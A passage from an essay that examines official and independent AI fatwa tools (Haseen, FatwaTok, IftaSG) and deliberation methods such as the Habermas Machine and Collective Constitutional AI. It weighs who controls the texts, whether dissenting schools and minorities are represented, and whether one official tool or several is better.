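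Dar al-Ifta's newer platform, Haseen, is much larger. Shorouk News' *بأكثر من 10 ملايين فتوى.. دار الإفتاء تطلق منصة «حصين» الإفتائية العالمية* (2026) announced on 23 October that Haseen would launch within two days with more than 10 million fatwas. In July, the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reported that the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, had described an AI project based on 3.2 million archived fatwas. If that project became Haseen, about two-thirds of the collection must have come from somewhere else. The collection could therefore include rulings that Dar al-Ifta disagrees with, but it isn't clear whether it does.

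Ayyad said in November that Haseen helps people reach religious knowledge and doesn't replace scholars, according to the news site Akhbar Misr al-Oruba. But even a tool that only retrieves what muftis have written can mislead someone if it shows an old fatwa without its date and country, because Dar al-Ifta teaches that a fatwa changes with time, place, people and circumstances.

Qatar's FatwaTok raises a similar problem. According to Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches AI-powered fatwa app FatwaTok*, scholars approve every fatwa in the app, and AI then summarises them. If a summary dropped one condition from a ruling on meat, users would read a ruling the scholars had not approved. The app also recommends fatwas based on what each person has viewed, so someone who reads strict rulings may well see more of them.

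| Tool | Who controls the texts | Do dissenting schools appear? | Does a person approve the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IftaSG | MUIS | Unclear | Yes, scholars oversee the final ruling |
| Diyanet platform | Not yet built | Undecided | Yes, under Çelik's proposal |
| FatwaPro | Dar al-Ifta | Unclear | Unclear who signs |
| Haseen | Dar al-Ifta | Unclear | Unclear for each reply |
| FatwaTok | Qatar's religious affairs ministry | Unclear | Yes for the fatwas, unclear for the summaries |

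The second column is easier to fill in than the third. A religious body that wanted to reassure dissenters could publish a list of the books and fatwa collections in its tool.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group deliberate without supplying the answer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

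Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings, favouring drafts that would beat the others in head-to-head votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

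The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included minority criticisms while respecting the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents gave similar results. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so the 56% doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that started with a false belief about Maliki law could end up agreeing on it.

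In later work, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used related methods with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The resulting statements, including demands to world leaders, had at least 84% agreement on each side. That level of agreement is impressive for such a conflict, but the participants were already working for peace.

A halal committee could use the machine to draft a statement that everyone accepts, such as "We agree that every ingredient must be halal, and we disagree about cells from living animals." But the machine rewards agreement, so it may also produce a statement vague enough for both sides to sign. An eight-point rise in agreement isn't necessarily a success for a tradition that accepts permanent disagreement.

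### Collective Constitutional AI

Collective Constitutional AI produces rules for a model, rather than a statement for one group as the Habermas Machine does. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote.

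The researchers chose statements with support in every group. Simplified, the score is

Consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose a Muslim community used this method, and 95% of each group agreed that every ingredient must be halal. That statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A statement accepting cells from living animals would score only 0.09 if 90% of one group and 10% of the other agreed with it.

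The researchers turned the chosen statements into a list of principles and trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to them. About half of the ideas matched the constitution Anthropic had written. The resulting model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on a test covering nine social categories, and about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

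The method leaves out the questions that divide people. In the example, the finished constitution wouldn't mention living animals, so the model would fall back on its training. A community could instead use the low scores to identify the questions on which the model should report both views and give no verdict.

No one seems to have published a trial of either method within a religious tradition. The obvious obstacle is that both give scholars and beginners equal weight. A community could let scholars vote on the law and everyone else vote on how the tool should behave, such as whether it should ask users which school they follow.

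### Who speaks for the community?

Somebody has to choose those scholars, and an official body may not represent everyone it speaks for. In 2016, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey discriminated against Alevis, a religious minority, by denying them the public religious services it provides to Sunni Muslims. A chatbot run by the Diyanet, Turkey's religious affairs directorate, and trained only on its answers would probably give an Alevi the Sunni rule without mentioning that Alevis have their own practice.

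Language can exclude people too. A member of Turkey's parliament (TBMM) asked in a written question why the Diyanet doesn't publish its sermons in Kurdish. Çelik, who suggests machine translation, mentions Arabic, English, German and French but not Kurdish, although software could make it easy to add a language.

Women may be missing from the texts as well as from the committee. In another parliamentary question (TBMM, 2025), one politician says that many women's organisations objected to a Diyanet sermon about women's clothing that August. A chatbot could repeat the sermon's position to everyone who asks, long after the Friday when imams read it out. In Israel, the High Court ruled in July 2025 that the Chief Rabbinate must let women take its exams in Jewish law. Before then, a tool that accepted rulings only from people who had passed those exams would have left women out.

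Enlarging the committee helps somewhat. Singapore's Fatwa Committee now has seven full members and 22 associates. MUIS's *Appointment of the new Fatwa Committee (2025-2028)* (2025) presents this change as improving representation and expertise. But if a larger committee publishes one ruling without the dissents, the tool still has only one answer to repeat.

### One official tool or several?

One argument for official control is that if Haseen gives a bad answer, people know which institution to complain to, and that institution can correct it for everyone. Unlike SheikhGPT, a fatwa office can also pass a difficult case to a mufti. Koru regards the fragmentation of religious authority in Turkey as a long-term problem, and several rival chatbots could make it worse.

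Official control is most useful where people need to act together. A town benefits from having one date for the end of Ramadan, even if its scholars calculate different dates. Neighbours don't need to agree about cultivated beef, because each can choose whether to eat it.

The case for several tools is that dissenters keep a voice and users can switch. If an Alevi association, a Maliki mosque and the Diyanet each ran a chatbot, comparing their answers would reveal disagreements that any one of them might hide. A government would also find it harder to change what every believer hears. But people could shop around for the most lenient answer, a habit Wiederblank warns against, and the richest group might still attract nearly everyone.

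The case for several tools seems stronger on matters where neighbours can differ, provided each tool states whose rulings it follows. The tools could share a register of dated, signed rulings, so that a small community could have a reliable chatbot without building everything itself. But someone would have to decide who may add entries. Allowing only state-recognised bodies would exclude the same people as an official chatbot, while allowing anyone would fill the register with rulings from self-appointed muftis. One compromise would be to admit any body that names its members, explains its reasoning and has a congregation that follows it, and to let users choose which bodies' rulings they receive. This would still exclude a new women's study circle until it had a congregation.
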